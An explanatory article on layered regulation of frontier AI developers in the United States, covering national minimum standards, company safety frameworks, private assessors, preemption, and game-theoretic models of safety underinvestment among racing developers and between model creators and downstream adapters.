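# Layered regulation of AI developers through national minimum standards and accredited safety frameworks

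## What a layered safety regime is

In a layered safety regime, one national law sets minimum duties for an industry and leaves the detail to written plans. Companies write most of these plans, and under some regimes states write them too. A public body or a publicly licensed private assessor then checks each plan against the national minimum. American workplace-safety law has used part of this arrangement since 1970, letting states run their own approved programmes. Legislators and advocacy groups in the United States now want something similar for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

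Supporters hope that such a regime will stop developers from saving money on safety while other people bear the risk. This is hard because some of the danger may arise while a model is being trained or used only inside the company, where a regulator sees very little.

### One developer and one model

A company that begins to train a general-purpose language model with more than 10^26 computing operations is a *frontier developer*, one of the few firms that train the most capable general models. Most American laws and bills on the subject start at that threshold. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a layered regime from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), only the largest training runs today reach it. The blueprint is a proposal, and ARI wants stricter rules than any now in force. But it specifies who does what, so it is a good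 guide to the layers.

The company must first meet the *national floor*, the minimum duties that bind every covered developer nationwide. In ARI's version, the company must publish a plan addressing five dangers: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattacks; the automation of AI research; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. The government decides how good the plan has to be, while the company chooses its own tests and must explain why they are sufficient.

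That plan is the company's *safety framework*, a written policy on how it identifies, measures and limits the severe risks of its models. Our company might commit to testing, at fixed points in training, whether the model gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon. It might also commit to holding back the release and tightening security around the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) if the result exceeds a stated level. Several companies published such documents before any law required them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and finds that all nine include a duty to write such a framework. A layered regime adds an outside standard for the document and a penalty for ignoring it.

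A company's engineers may use a model to write code and run experiments months before its release. ARI would count this internal use as deployment because a model can cross a dangerous threshold before any customer has access to it. A regime that began at the point of sale would not cover those months.

Now somebody has to check. ARI separates two questions that are easy to run together. One is compliance: does the company do what its framework commits it to do? The other is adequacy: does the framework itself meet the national floor? A company can keep scrupulously to a feeble plan, or write an admirable plan and leave it in a drawer, so a check on one question tells the public little about the other. Once a framework has passed the adequacy test it is an *accredited framework*. (American texts more often use "accredited" of the checkers than of the plan.)

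The checkers may be government examiners or *licensed assessors*, private bodies that the government has authorised to examine developers. American texts call such a body an independent verification organization, or IVO. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), describes independent verification as a middle ground between companies assessing themselves and the government reviewing them directly. How much authority to give private assessors is disputed. ARI would eventually let them judge compliance but never adequacy, because judgments of adequacy shape what the next round of standards requires.

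The state is the last layer. After the company has satisfied the national authority, its home state may want a further report or a harder test. The state's power to require one depends on *preemption*, the displacement of state law by national law. Under *floor preemption*, national law displaces only weaker state rules, so the state can still require the report or test. Under *ceiling preemption*, it also displaces stricter state rules, so the company can decline. ARI's blueprint adopts floor preemption.

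### Company frameworks and state plans

In discussions of layered regulation, the word "plan" can refer to either a company's safety framework or a state plan. A safety framework binds the company that wrote it and covers that company's own models. Once the framework is approved, inspectors can use it as a standard for judging the company. A *state plan* is a state's programme for regulating all the firms within its borders. Once a national authority approves the plan, state officials take over enforcement from national ones. A developer could easily be subject to both, with state officials holding it to its own framework.

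The two documents are also open to different abuses. A company is tempted to promise little so that it can comply cheaply. A state may copy the national rules word for word and then enforce them leniently because it wants the jobs.

An ordinary state law differs from a state plan. California, for example, can legislate on frontier developers without national approval, and its laws do not take over any of a national agency's work. ARI's blueprint relies on company frameworks and lets states pass laws stricter than the national minimum, but does not require them to submit programmes for approval. State plans are used in other industries and are still only an idea for AI.

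### The alternatives

One alternative is a single detailed national rulebook, with an agency that approves each product. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on whether the American constitution would permit the licensing of models, uses the regulation of aviation, medicines and nuclear power as templates. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design, including all its parts, and separately approves the manufacture of copies. Such a system gives everyone the same rules and requires developers to prove before release that their products meet them. But officials must write requirements precise enough to certify against, and AI changes faster than rules usually do. According to CSIS, European Union legislators worded the AI Act's duties for frontier models broadly because generative AI was so new, and left the specific measures to a voluntary Code of Practice.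 The European arrangement is therefore closer to a layered regime than to a rulebook.

The second option is to rely on state law alone. This lets states experiment, and CSIS argues that the experiments have been informative, since the most prescriptive state bills failed and the modest ones passed. But coverage then depends on each state's politics. In 2026, Utah considered a bill for developers above the same 10^26 threshold. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

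Industry objects to state law because of its cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. That count covers state AI legislation of every kind. CSIS found that the state bills on frontier developers have grown more alike as they advanced, each losing its most controversial parts. The complaint about a patchwork seems stronger for areas like age verification, where state rules conflict, than for frontier models.

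Voluntary commitments cost the government nothing and draw on the people who know the models best. Companies can revise them quickly, but that also means they can quickly weaken them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* charges that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them. ARI campaigns for binding rules, so readers might discount the charge somewhat, but slow adoption is a problem even when companies keep their promises. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the hope that good practice will spread by imitation, observes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published the one often held up as the example.

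The best case for voluntary restraint is probably Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep its Mythos model from the public and offer it only to vetted organisations, because it was good at finding security holes in software. CSIS credits the company for this but points out that no authority could have compelled the decision and that another firm might have decided differently.

Compared with these three, a layered regime sets a minimum that no developer can opt out of, while the people with the technical knowledge still write the technical detail. It is less certain what the rules require in a given case, because much of their content is in documents that differ from company to company. The regime also depends heavily on its examiners, who work largely from information that the company holds. If they are credulous or too few, the regime amounts to voluntary commitments with official approval.

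### American law in December 2026

The United States has some parts of a layered safety regime, but they don't yet form a working system. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and California's has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). There is no comprehensive federal statute. The president signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025, section on the American states) notes that generally only an act of Congress can displace them.

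The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Trahan is now rewriting it to replace broader preemption with floor preemption, but has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will face a Republican president. The law firm Crowell & Moring calls the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). At a Washington panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year, while the industry's representative expected some movement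 but questioned how far it would go (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The federal government has intervened even without a statute. In June 2026, according to ARI, the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme, but developers have no published standard for judging in advance whether a model will pass.

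### Three kinds of free-riding

*Free-riding* means benefiting from others' safety efforts while contributing less. In AI, it can occur between rival developers, between firms at different points in the same supply chain, and between states.

If one laboratory spends three months testing a model, a competitor that skips the tests can reach customers first and still benefit from whatever public trust the careful laboratory has earned for the industry. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes competition between laboratories as a race to the bottom on safety. The industry has a body for coordinating risk management, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include every major laboratory except xAI, according to the article. But the Forum cannot compel anyone to join, and no government oversees it.

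Firms along the supply chain are partners. *Upstream* firms train, test and internally use a general model, and *downstream* firms adapt and deploy it, for example as a tool for hospitals. Both earn money from the finished product and either can make it safer, so each has a reason to leave the work to the other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this relation as a game in which a regulator sets a minimum safety standard for one or both sides, and the firms then choose how much to invest. A minimum standard that binds all frontier developers equally would do much to address rivalry between them, but it might not protect a hospital whose supplier assumed that the upstream developer had run the tests.

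Free-riding between states gets much less attention, and participants in the AI debate seldom call it by that name. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the December panel, came close to describing it when he proposed that states keep authority over matters such as deepfakes and fraud while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Suppose a strict rule would cost firms in one state $100 million and spare the whole country $1 billion in expected harm. If the state has 2 percent of the population and the harm would fall evenly, its own residents gain only $20 million. A legislature that considers only its own residents' interests will reject the rule, although the country would come out $900 million ahead. It may also reason that California already makes the big developers publish their frameworks, which anyone in Utah can read for free.

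A national minimum standard can in principle correct the incentives of both companies and states, but only where somebody notices a breach. Much of what matters in AI development is *hidden action*, conduct that affects risk but that the regulator cannot observe directly, such as cutting a test short or using a model internally before anyone has examined it. Deterrence therefore depends on the *expected penalty*, the probability that the authorities detect and punish a violation multiplied by the size of the penalty. If they catch one violation in twenty and the fine is $1 million, the expected penalty is $50,000. A company that cares only about money will skip a test if doing so saves it $5 million. Better detection alone would not change its decision, because even a certain fine of $1 million is less than the saving. To deter the company, the fine has to exceed $100 million if the authorities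 catch one violation in twenty, or $10 million if they catch half.

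## Why competing developers spend too little on safety

A developer that skips a $5 million safety test keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the extra risk. The rest falls on the public and on competitors, who could lose customers and face industry-wide emergency rules if the developer has a serious accident. Skipping the test also gives the developer a head start over more careful rivals. A simple game-theoretic model can separate these causes of underspending and show how much each one matters under given assumptions.

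### A game between five developers

Suppose that n developers each choose a level of safety effort, s, which covers testing, security and the time spent waiting for results. Each developer's payoff is

payoff = (L/n) × (sum of all efforts) − c·s²/2 − k × (own effort − rivals' average effort)

The first term is the benefit of a safer industry. Each additional unit of effort is worth L to the developers as a group, and they share this benefit equally, whoever made the effort. The second term is the direct cost of effort, which rises faster and faster because developers take the cheap precautions first. The third is the cost of being slower. A developer that is more careful than its rivals falls behind them, at a cost of k for each unit of difference, and one that is less careful gets ahead.

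With no rule in force, a developer compares what one more unit of effort brings it with what that unit costs. The unit brings L/n in shared safety. It costs c·s in direct effort and k in lost speed. The developer stops where the two sides are equal, which gives

s = (L/n − k)/c

or zero if k is larger than L/n. The rivals' efforts do not appear in the formula, so this choice is best for the developer however careful or careless the others are.

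If the developers could choose together, they would count the full benefit L of each unit. The speed term would cancel out, because the others gain whatever ground one developer loses. Their best joint choice is therefore s = L/c.

With five developers, L = 10, c = 1 and k = 1, each developer acting alone chooses an effort of 10/5 − 1 = 1, while the joint best is 10 each. Each developer receives 2 × 5 − 0.5 = 9.5 when all choose 1, but would receive 2 × 50 − 50 = 50 if all chose 10. Most of the shortfall in this example comes from sharing the benefit, since each developer would choose only 2 even with no loss from being slower (k = 0). Adding competitors lowers each developer's effort if L stays the same. Two developers would choose 4 each, and ten would choose 0.

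Now suppose a national floor requires an effort of at least 6. Every developer would like to do less, so each does exactly 6 and receives 2 × 30 − 18 = 42. Nobody falls behind, because they all slow down together. Any common effort between 1 and 19 leaves these developers better off than having no rule, so the legislature doesn't need to find the perfect level.

But the floor hasn't changed each developer's private incentive. If one secretly drops to 1 while the other four stay at 6, it saves 17.5 in direct costs, gains 5 from being faster and loses 10 in shared safety. Its payoff rises by 12.5 to 54.5, while each of the other four loses 11.25. The table gives the payoffs for every split between developers at 6 and developers at 1.

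| Developers at 6 | Payoff to each developer at 6 | Payoff to each developer at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.5 |
| 1 | −3 | 20.75 |
| 2 | 8.25 | 32 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 43.25 |
| 4 | 30.75 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 42 | – |

Whatever the others do, a developer gains 12.5 by cutting its safety spending from 6 to 1. Unilateral safety commitments are fragile because a company that volunteers to spend 6 on its own lowers its payoff from 9.5 to −3. A minimum standard would still need enforcement, because developers do better by complying than by cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds 12.5.

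### What the game leaves out

L counts only the developers' own losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many AI harms fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Suppose each unit of effort also reduces the public's losses by 10. The best level for society is then 20, twice what the developers would choose even if they cooperated perfectly. At 20, each developer's payoff would be zero, less than with no rule at all. Developers would therefore sincerely support a floor of 6 or 10 but oppose one of 20.

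Real developers also differ in size and skill. If safety effort costs one small company four times as much as the others (c = 4), a floor of 6 leaves it with a payoff of −12, and it would do better with no regulation. This is an argument for exempting small companies, as the threshold of 10^26 operations in effect does. A large developer might also support a high floor partly because it would hurt a smaller competitor.

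The omission people raise most often in political debate is foreign rivals. If one of the five developers is abroad and beyond the reach of the law, it stays at 1 and free-rides on the others. The four domestic developers still receive 30.75 each, more than three times their payoff without a floor. If the floor covers only two of the five, those two receive 8.25 each, slightly less than they would without it. One foreign competitor therefore doesn't defeat the case for a national floor, but the case depends on how much of the industry the floor covers.

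Governments may care about more than their companies' profits, and many treat leadership in AI as a matter of security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual view of this contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best move whatever the other does. Racing may not serve a country's own interest if it makes a catastrophe likely enough and also provokes the opponent to race. The five-developer game can't settle this because it assumes that rivals don't react to one another.

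The game also leaves out two other important features of competition. Developers play it only once, so they can't sustain any agreement that depends on future retaliation, and customers pay nothing extra for safety.

### Published models of AI races

In most published models of AI races, as in the small game, competition reduces safety. The models differ in how much of the problem comes from the race itself and in whether more information helps.

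*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins everything. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. The teams also have a level of "enmity", e, which runs from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

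When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity lowers the five-team figure to 60 percent. A high μ also reduces the danger, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

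Surprisingly, if all the teams know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster in the same example rises to about 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. If this were generally true, laws that make developers publish what their models can do could increase the risk. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), who studied states racing to build a dangerous military technology, found public information less risky on balance than private information. Rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically, but those who learn that they are far apart compete less. Both papers examine knowledge of rivals' capabilities. Knowledge of their safety efforts is different because nobody can enforce an agreement without it.

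Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, are the main source for the claim that regulating a race can do harm. In their model, developers imitate whichever strategies earn the most. An unsafe developer moves faster than a safe one by a factor that can be written v, but risks a personal setback, with probability p, that wipes out its gains. When the race is short and the prize large, three outcomes are possible:

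- If p is above 1 − 1/(3v), developers choose safety without being told to.
- If p is below 1 − 1/v, unsafe development is better even for the group, and regulation would reduce welfare.
- Between these values the group would do better with safety, but imitation drives everyone to be unsafe, so regulation helps.

For developers who gain 50 percent in speed by ignoring safety, the middle range runs from a 33 percent risk to a 78 percent risk. In a long race, where steady income along the way matters more than the final prize, safe strategies do much better without any rule. These are good reasons not to assume that every race needs a regulator. But Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff of the racers, and a 30 percent chance of disaster might be a good bet for the companies even if it could be terrible for people who own no shares in them.

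*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited pool of resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for the winner. A catastrophe would harm a firm that had dropped out just as much, so each firm may as well stay in and try to win. According to the University of Chicago's summary of the work, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita thinks this may explain why some companies ask for regulation, since common constraints relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

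In the five-developer example, the race accounts for one unit of the nine-unit shortfall, and the rest arises because each developer bears only part of the risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attributes a much larger share of the danger to the race. In Gan's model, three laboratories choose how much computing power to devote to making models more capable during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They get through this period in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. Gan attributes about 65 percent of the resulting difference in the probability of catastrophe to the contest for the prize if racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 44 percent if it carries a 25 percent chance.

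These percentages are tentative because the 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest to match his assumption that the laboratories devote half their computing power to capability research, so the contest makes up whatever the other forces in the model don't account for. Still, the comparison shows how much the size of k relative to L/n matters. If k in the small game were 1.9 instead of 1, each developer's effort would fall to 0.1.

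One of Gan's results matters for what national minimum standards should contain. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research, up from 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 54 percent. A common limit on the pace of research would cut it to about 4 percent. The small game does not show this difference because its "effort" includes going slowly. Real safety rules often require tests and audits without limiting speed. Gan argues that the audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, may reduce risk but leave each laboratory with as much to gain from speeding up as before.

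The models also differ on what happens when a single company slows down. In the small game, its rivals don't react. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect competitors to slow down too if its commitment is convincing. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

If the five developers play their game repeatedly, they can restrain one another without a government, provided they discover cheating soon enough. Suppose each values a payoff in the next round at 80 percent of the same payoff now. They agree to stay at 6, and to all return to 1 for good once they discover a cheat. The cheat gains 12.5 in each round before discovery and loses 32.5 in each round afterwards. The agreement therefore holds only if they discover cheating within five rounds.

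Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study this possibility with two firms that continually adjust their speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of it. When the hazard is low, restraint can't last and the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, and at high levels the firms no longer have reason to race despite the hazard. Hiding new capabilities until deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This matters for AI companies because they use their models internally before releasing them.

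In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops development can't restart. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster arrives. Faster detection usually helps, but when the firms only partly trust each other, it can at first make things worse because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Both papers assume two firms, and a private agreement among five or six would presumably be harder to maintain.

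There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on pairs of people who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules. A safe choice earned one unit of progress and an unsafe choice earned 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants' choices reflected early momentum, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as their attitude to risk. This supports including something like k in a model. But each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player's winnings, so the experiment provides little evidence about free-riding on the safety of others.

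### Do customers and courts already reward safety?

The main objection to this argument is that companies in other industries also compete on speed and don't usually sell lethal products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the reasons: customers pay less for products they consider unsafe, a bad accident damages a company's reputation, and injured people sue. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise acknowledges that the long-term value of user trust might create stronger incentives for safety than short-term competition suggests.

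Being first may also be worth less than the racing models assume. An essay in Lawfare argues that competitors quickly copy AI advances and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep early leaders on top. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), by contrast, argues that early entrants do gain an advantage, because they collect user data that improves their models and because customers find it hard to leave an assistant that knows their habits. If the Lawfare essay is right and k is zero, each of the five developers chooses an effort of 2, which is better than 1 but still far below 10.

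Customers can raise safety spending further by moving towards safer developers. If each unit by which a developer's effort exceeds its rivals' average earns it r in extra business, its best choice becomes (L/n − k + r)/c. When r is 5, every developer chooses 6 without any law, and when r is 9, they all choose the joint best of 10. Above 9, they spend more on safety than is good for their combined profits, because each is trying to take customers from the others.

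Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, derives a similar result for companies that build products on someone else's model. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, although the supplier of the underlying model may invest too little. His example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. A customer who gets bad advice can complain and go elsewhere. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks from his analysis.

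For the severe risks that frontier laws address, r is probably much smaller. Customers can reward only what they can see, and Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers can judge the safety of a complex model any better than passengers can judge aviation software. If customers notice only half of each difference in effort, the reward for visible effort has to be 18 to produce the joint best. They notice nothing when a developer uses an unreleased model internally. Even a well-informed buyer of a coding assistant has little selfish reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help somebody else build a weapon. Developers also share part of their reputation. If one developer's accident makes the public distrust all AI companies, that loss is part of L, and each developer considers only a fifth of it.

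Liability can protect people who aren't customers. In the earlier case, where each unit of effort spares the public 10, each developer chooses an effort level of 11 instead of 1 if courts make it pay for all the public harm that its own lack of effort causes. That is still below society's best level of 20, because developers ignore the benefit of their effort to one another and fear being slower. If courts can trace only half the harm to its source, the chosen level falls to 6. Askell and colleagues add that a company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages is weakest for the largest disasters.

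Choi and colleagues model how liability affects two firms deciding whether to deploy a possibly unsafe AI immediately or test it first. For a single firm, the right amount of liability depends on benefits as well as harms, because a company that keeps only part of the value it creates would be too cautious if it had to pay for all the damage. With two firms, competition can cause premature deployment even when liability aligns the firms' joint interest with society's. Deployment can also come too late, because a firm may wait to learn from its rival's experience when testing is poor and the two systems are alike. Choi and colleagues think direct regulation based on risk assessment may be justified where policymakers can't do much about the advantage of being first.

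Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues suggest that the industry has avoided a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure together make companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. This example supports combining minimum standards with liability and market pressure more than it supports relying on liability and market pressure alone. For AI, the size of r is largely guesswork. The *International AI Safety Report* noted in 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as a question for future research.

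## When rules reach only the firms that adapt a model

A company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes usually starts from a general model that another firm trained. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer describes how the two firms divide the safety work. The developer of the general model makes choices about training, general testing, safeguards and documentation. The software company handles clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. If a law puts duties on the software company alone, the developer may do less, and the finished product can be less safe than it would have been with no law.

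Laufer and colleagues derived this result from a game-theoretic model in a paper since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The result matters for layered regulation because a national minimum standard can bind upstream firms, downstream firms or both.

### The creator and the specialist

The game has an upstream *creator* and a downstream *specialist*, which adapts the creator's model for one market. A regulator sets the rules and then stands aside. In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and events run in this order:

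1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the creator's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.
2. The firms agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The creator pays to bring the model up to some level of safety, or drops out.
4. The specialist sees that level and pays to raise it further, or drops out.
5. The firms sell the product and share the revenue. If either has dropped out, both get nothing.

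Customers pay more for a safer product, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Let g be the safety of the creator's model, f the safety of the finished product and δ the creator's share of the revenue. With the simplest numbers for prices and costs, the payoffs are

creator's payoff = δ × f − g²

specialist's payoff = (1 − δ) × f − (f − g)²

Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. Each extra unit of safety then brings each firm half a unit of revenue, and each firm stops adding safety when the next unit would cost it more than that. Each firm adds 0.25, so the finished product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

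### How a weak rule lowers safety

Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.4 and asks nothing of the creator. The product already reaches 0.5, but the rule still changes what the specialist does with a poor starting model. Before the rule, the specialist added 0.25 to whatever it received, so if the creator had done nothing, the product would have reached only 0.25. Under the rule, the specialist has to bring the product to 0.4 before selling it.

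If the creator stays at 0.25, it earns 0.1875 as before. If it does nothing, the specialist does all the work, the product reaches 0.4, and the creator collects half the revenue, 0.2, at no cost. So the creator does nothing. The specialist earns only 0.04, but that is better than dropping out. Both firms obey the law, but final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

The table shows what the formulas give for this and other rules when the firms split the revenue equally.

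| Minimum safety level | Creator's effort | Final safety | Creator's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Creator 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Creator 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

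With an equal split, the rule backfires at any threshold between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the creator would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so it acts as it would without the rule. At 0.5 or above, a product that complies is at least as safe as it would have been without the rule. A "weak" rule here is one that requires no more safety than the firms would have delivered anyway. In this example, the rule can reduce the product's safety by at most about a quarter.

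A creator with a larger share of the revenue keeps more of what the specialist's extra work earns. Backfiring starts at a threshold of about 0.3 if the creator takes 80 percent, and at 0.45 if it takes 20 percent. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game some weak threshold backfires whenever both firms receive a share.

In the fully worked example, the threshold is 0.49 and the firms choose how to split revenue after learning of the rule. They pick the split that maximises their combined payoff, which gives the creator about 88 percent. The specialist's share is then so small that the specialist would drop out unless the creator did half the work. The creator therefore invests 0.245, slightly less than before, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The creator's payoff roughly doubles, from 0.1875 to 0.37, while the specialist's falls to zero.

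A real specialist would probably refuse that bargain. But simulations by Laufer and colleagues show that the rule also backfires when the firms bargain in ways that protect both of them. If they choose the split that leaves them equally well off, the formulas put the creator's effort at zero and final safety at 0.49. Each firm's payoff is about 0.125, a third less than without the rule, so in this case the weak rule hurts the firms as well as their customers.

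The full version of the game adds a second quality, performance, on which both firms can also spend money. Its main illustration has one creator and three specialists in different fields. The regulator requires all three finished products to reach a safety level of 1.2 but sets no minimum for the creator. Two of the three products end up less safe than with no rule, and the sum of the three safety levels also falls. The paper graphs the levels before and after without giving the numbers, but those two products must have started above 1.2, since a product that complies can't be below it. When the creator must also reach 0.8, the loss disappears and the least safe of the three products improves. In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues show all three products becoming less safe when the rule applies only to the specialists.

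The simulations also suggest that when only the specialist faces a rule, the creator spends on performance alone and leaves safety to the specialist. In practice, a developer might cut things like third-party safety audits, according to PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*.

### Rules for the creator, or for both firms

A rule that binds only the creator doesn't backfire, because the specialist still adds 0.25 to whatever it receives. If the creator must reach 0.4, the finished product reaches 0.65. The creator pays for the improvement and earns slightly less than before, while the specialist earns more.

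Rules for both firms can leave both of them better off. If the creator must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. More generally, when the firms split the revenue equally, both gain from any total safety requirement between 0.5 and 1.5 if each must contribute half.

Without a law, the firms could promise each other the same thing, but the specialist would have a reason to break the promise. Once the creator has reached 0.5, the specialist does best to stop at 0.75. That earns it 0.3125 instead of 0.25 and leaves the creator with 0.125. The creator foresees this and never goes beyond 0.25. A law that binds both firms lets each invest without fear that the other will hold back. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

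As in the game between rival developers, the rule that suits the firms best may be too lenient for the public. Their joint profit peaks at a safety level of 1, but they would still make the product if the law required a level as high as 2.

Covering both firms also achieves little if the creator's threshold is too low. Suppose the creator must reach 0.05 and the finished product 0.4. The creator does the bare minimum, earns 0.1975, and safety still falls to 0.4. But a threshold of 0.25 for the creator, the level it would choose with no law, is enough to keep the finished product at 0.5 or above, whatever the specialist's threshold. A national floor that only stops upstream developers from falling below current practice could therefore be worth having.

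### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The game is theoretical and isn't based on data. Laufer and colleagues think testing each way of targeting regulation in practice would be prohibitively difficult, and Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The weight the result deserves depends on whether the game's assumptions describe real AI companies.

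The creator cuts back because it moves first and knows the specialist will see the shortfall and make it up. If the two firms chose at the same time, each would add 0.25 and a threshold of 0.4 would change nothing. This order is realistic for a single product, because somebody has to train a model before anyone can adapt it. It is less realistic over several years, because developers release new versions and a specialist disappointed with one can refuse to buy the next.

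The specialist must also be able to see how safe the model is. Laufer himself notes that a company building on somebody else's model can't easily find the weaknesses it has inherited. If the specialist overlooks a shortfall, the product may fall below the legal minimum without anyone noticing. In that respect, the game overstates how well rules for specialists work.

Treating safety as a single quantity that either firm can supply is also optimistic. A medical software company can check summaries for errors, but it can't go back and secure the servers the developer used for training. The game also assumes that the specialist can only add safety, but Laufer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, especially when anyone can download its weights. That is a reason to regulate specialists, whatever the law requires of creators.

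The backfiring depends on the kind of contract the firms can sign, and in the game they can only divide revenue by percentages. At the threshold of 0.4, the creator does nothing and earns 0.2, while the specialist earns 0.04. If the creator went back to a safety level of 0.25, it would lose only 0.0125 and the specialist would gain 0.1475. The specialist could pay the creator 0.05 for a model at that level, and both firms would earn more. A contract that pays for safety directly would therefore keep the threshold from backfiring in this example. Laufer and colleagues leave such contracts to future work. A large hospital chain might be able to negotiate one, but a small software company that buys access on standard terms probably couldn't, and neither could enforce it without a way to check the model.

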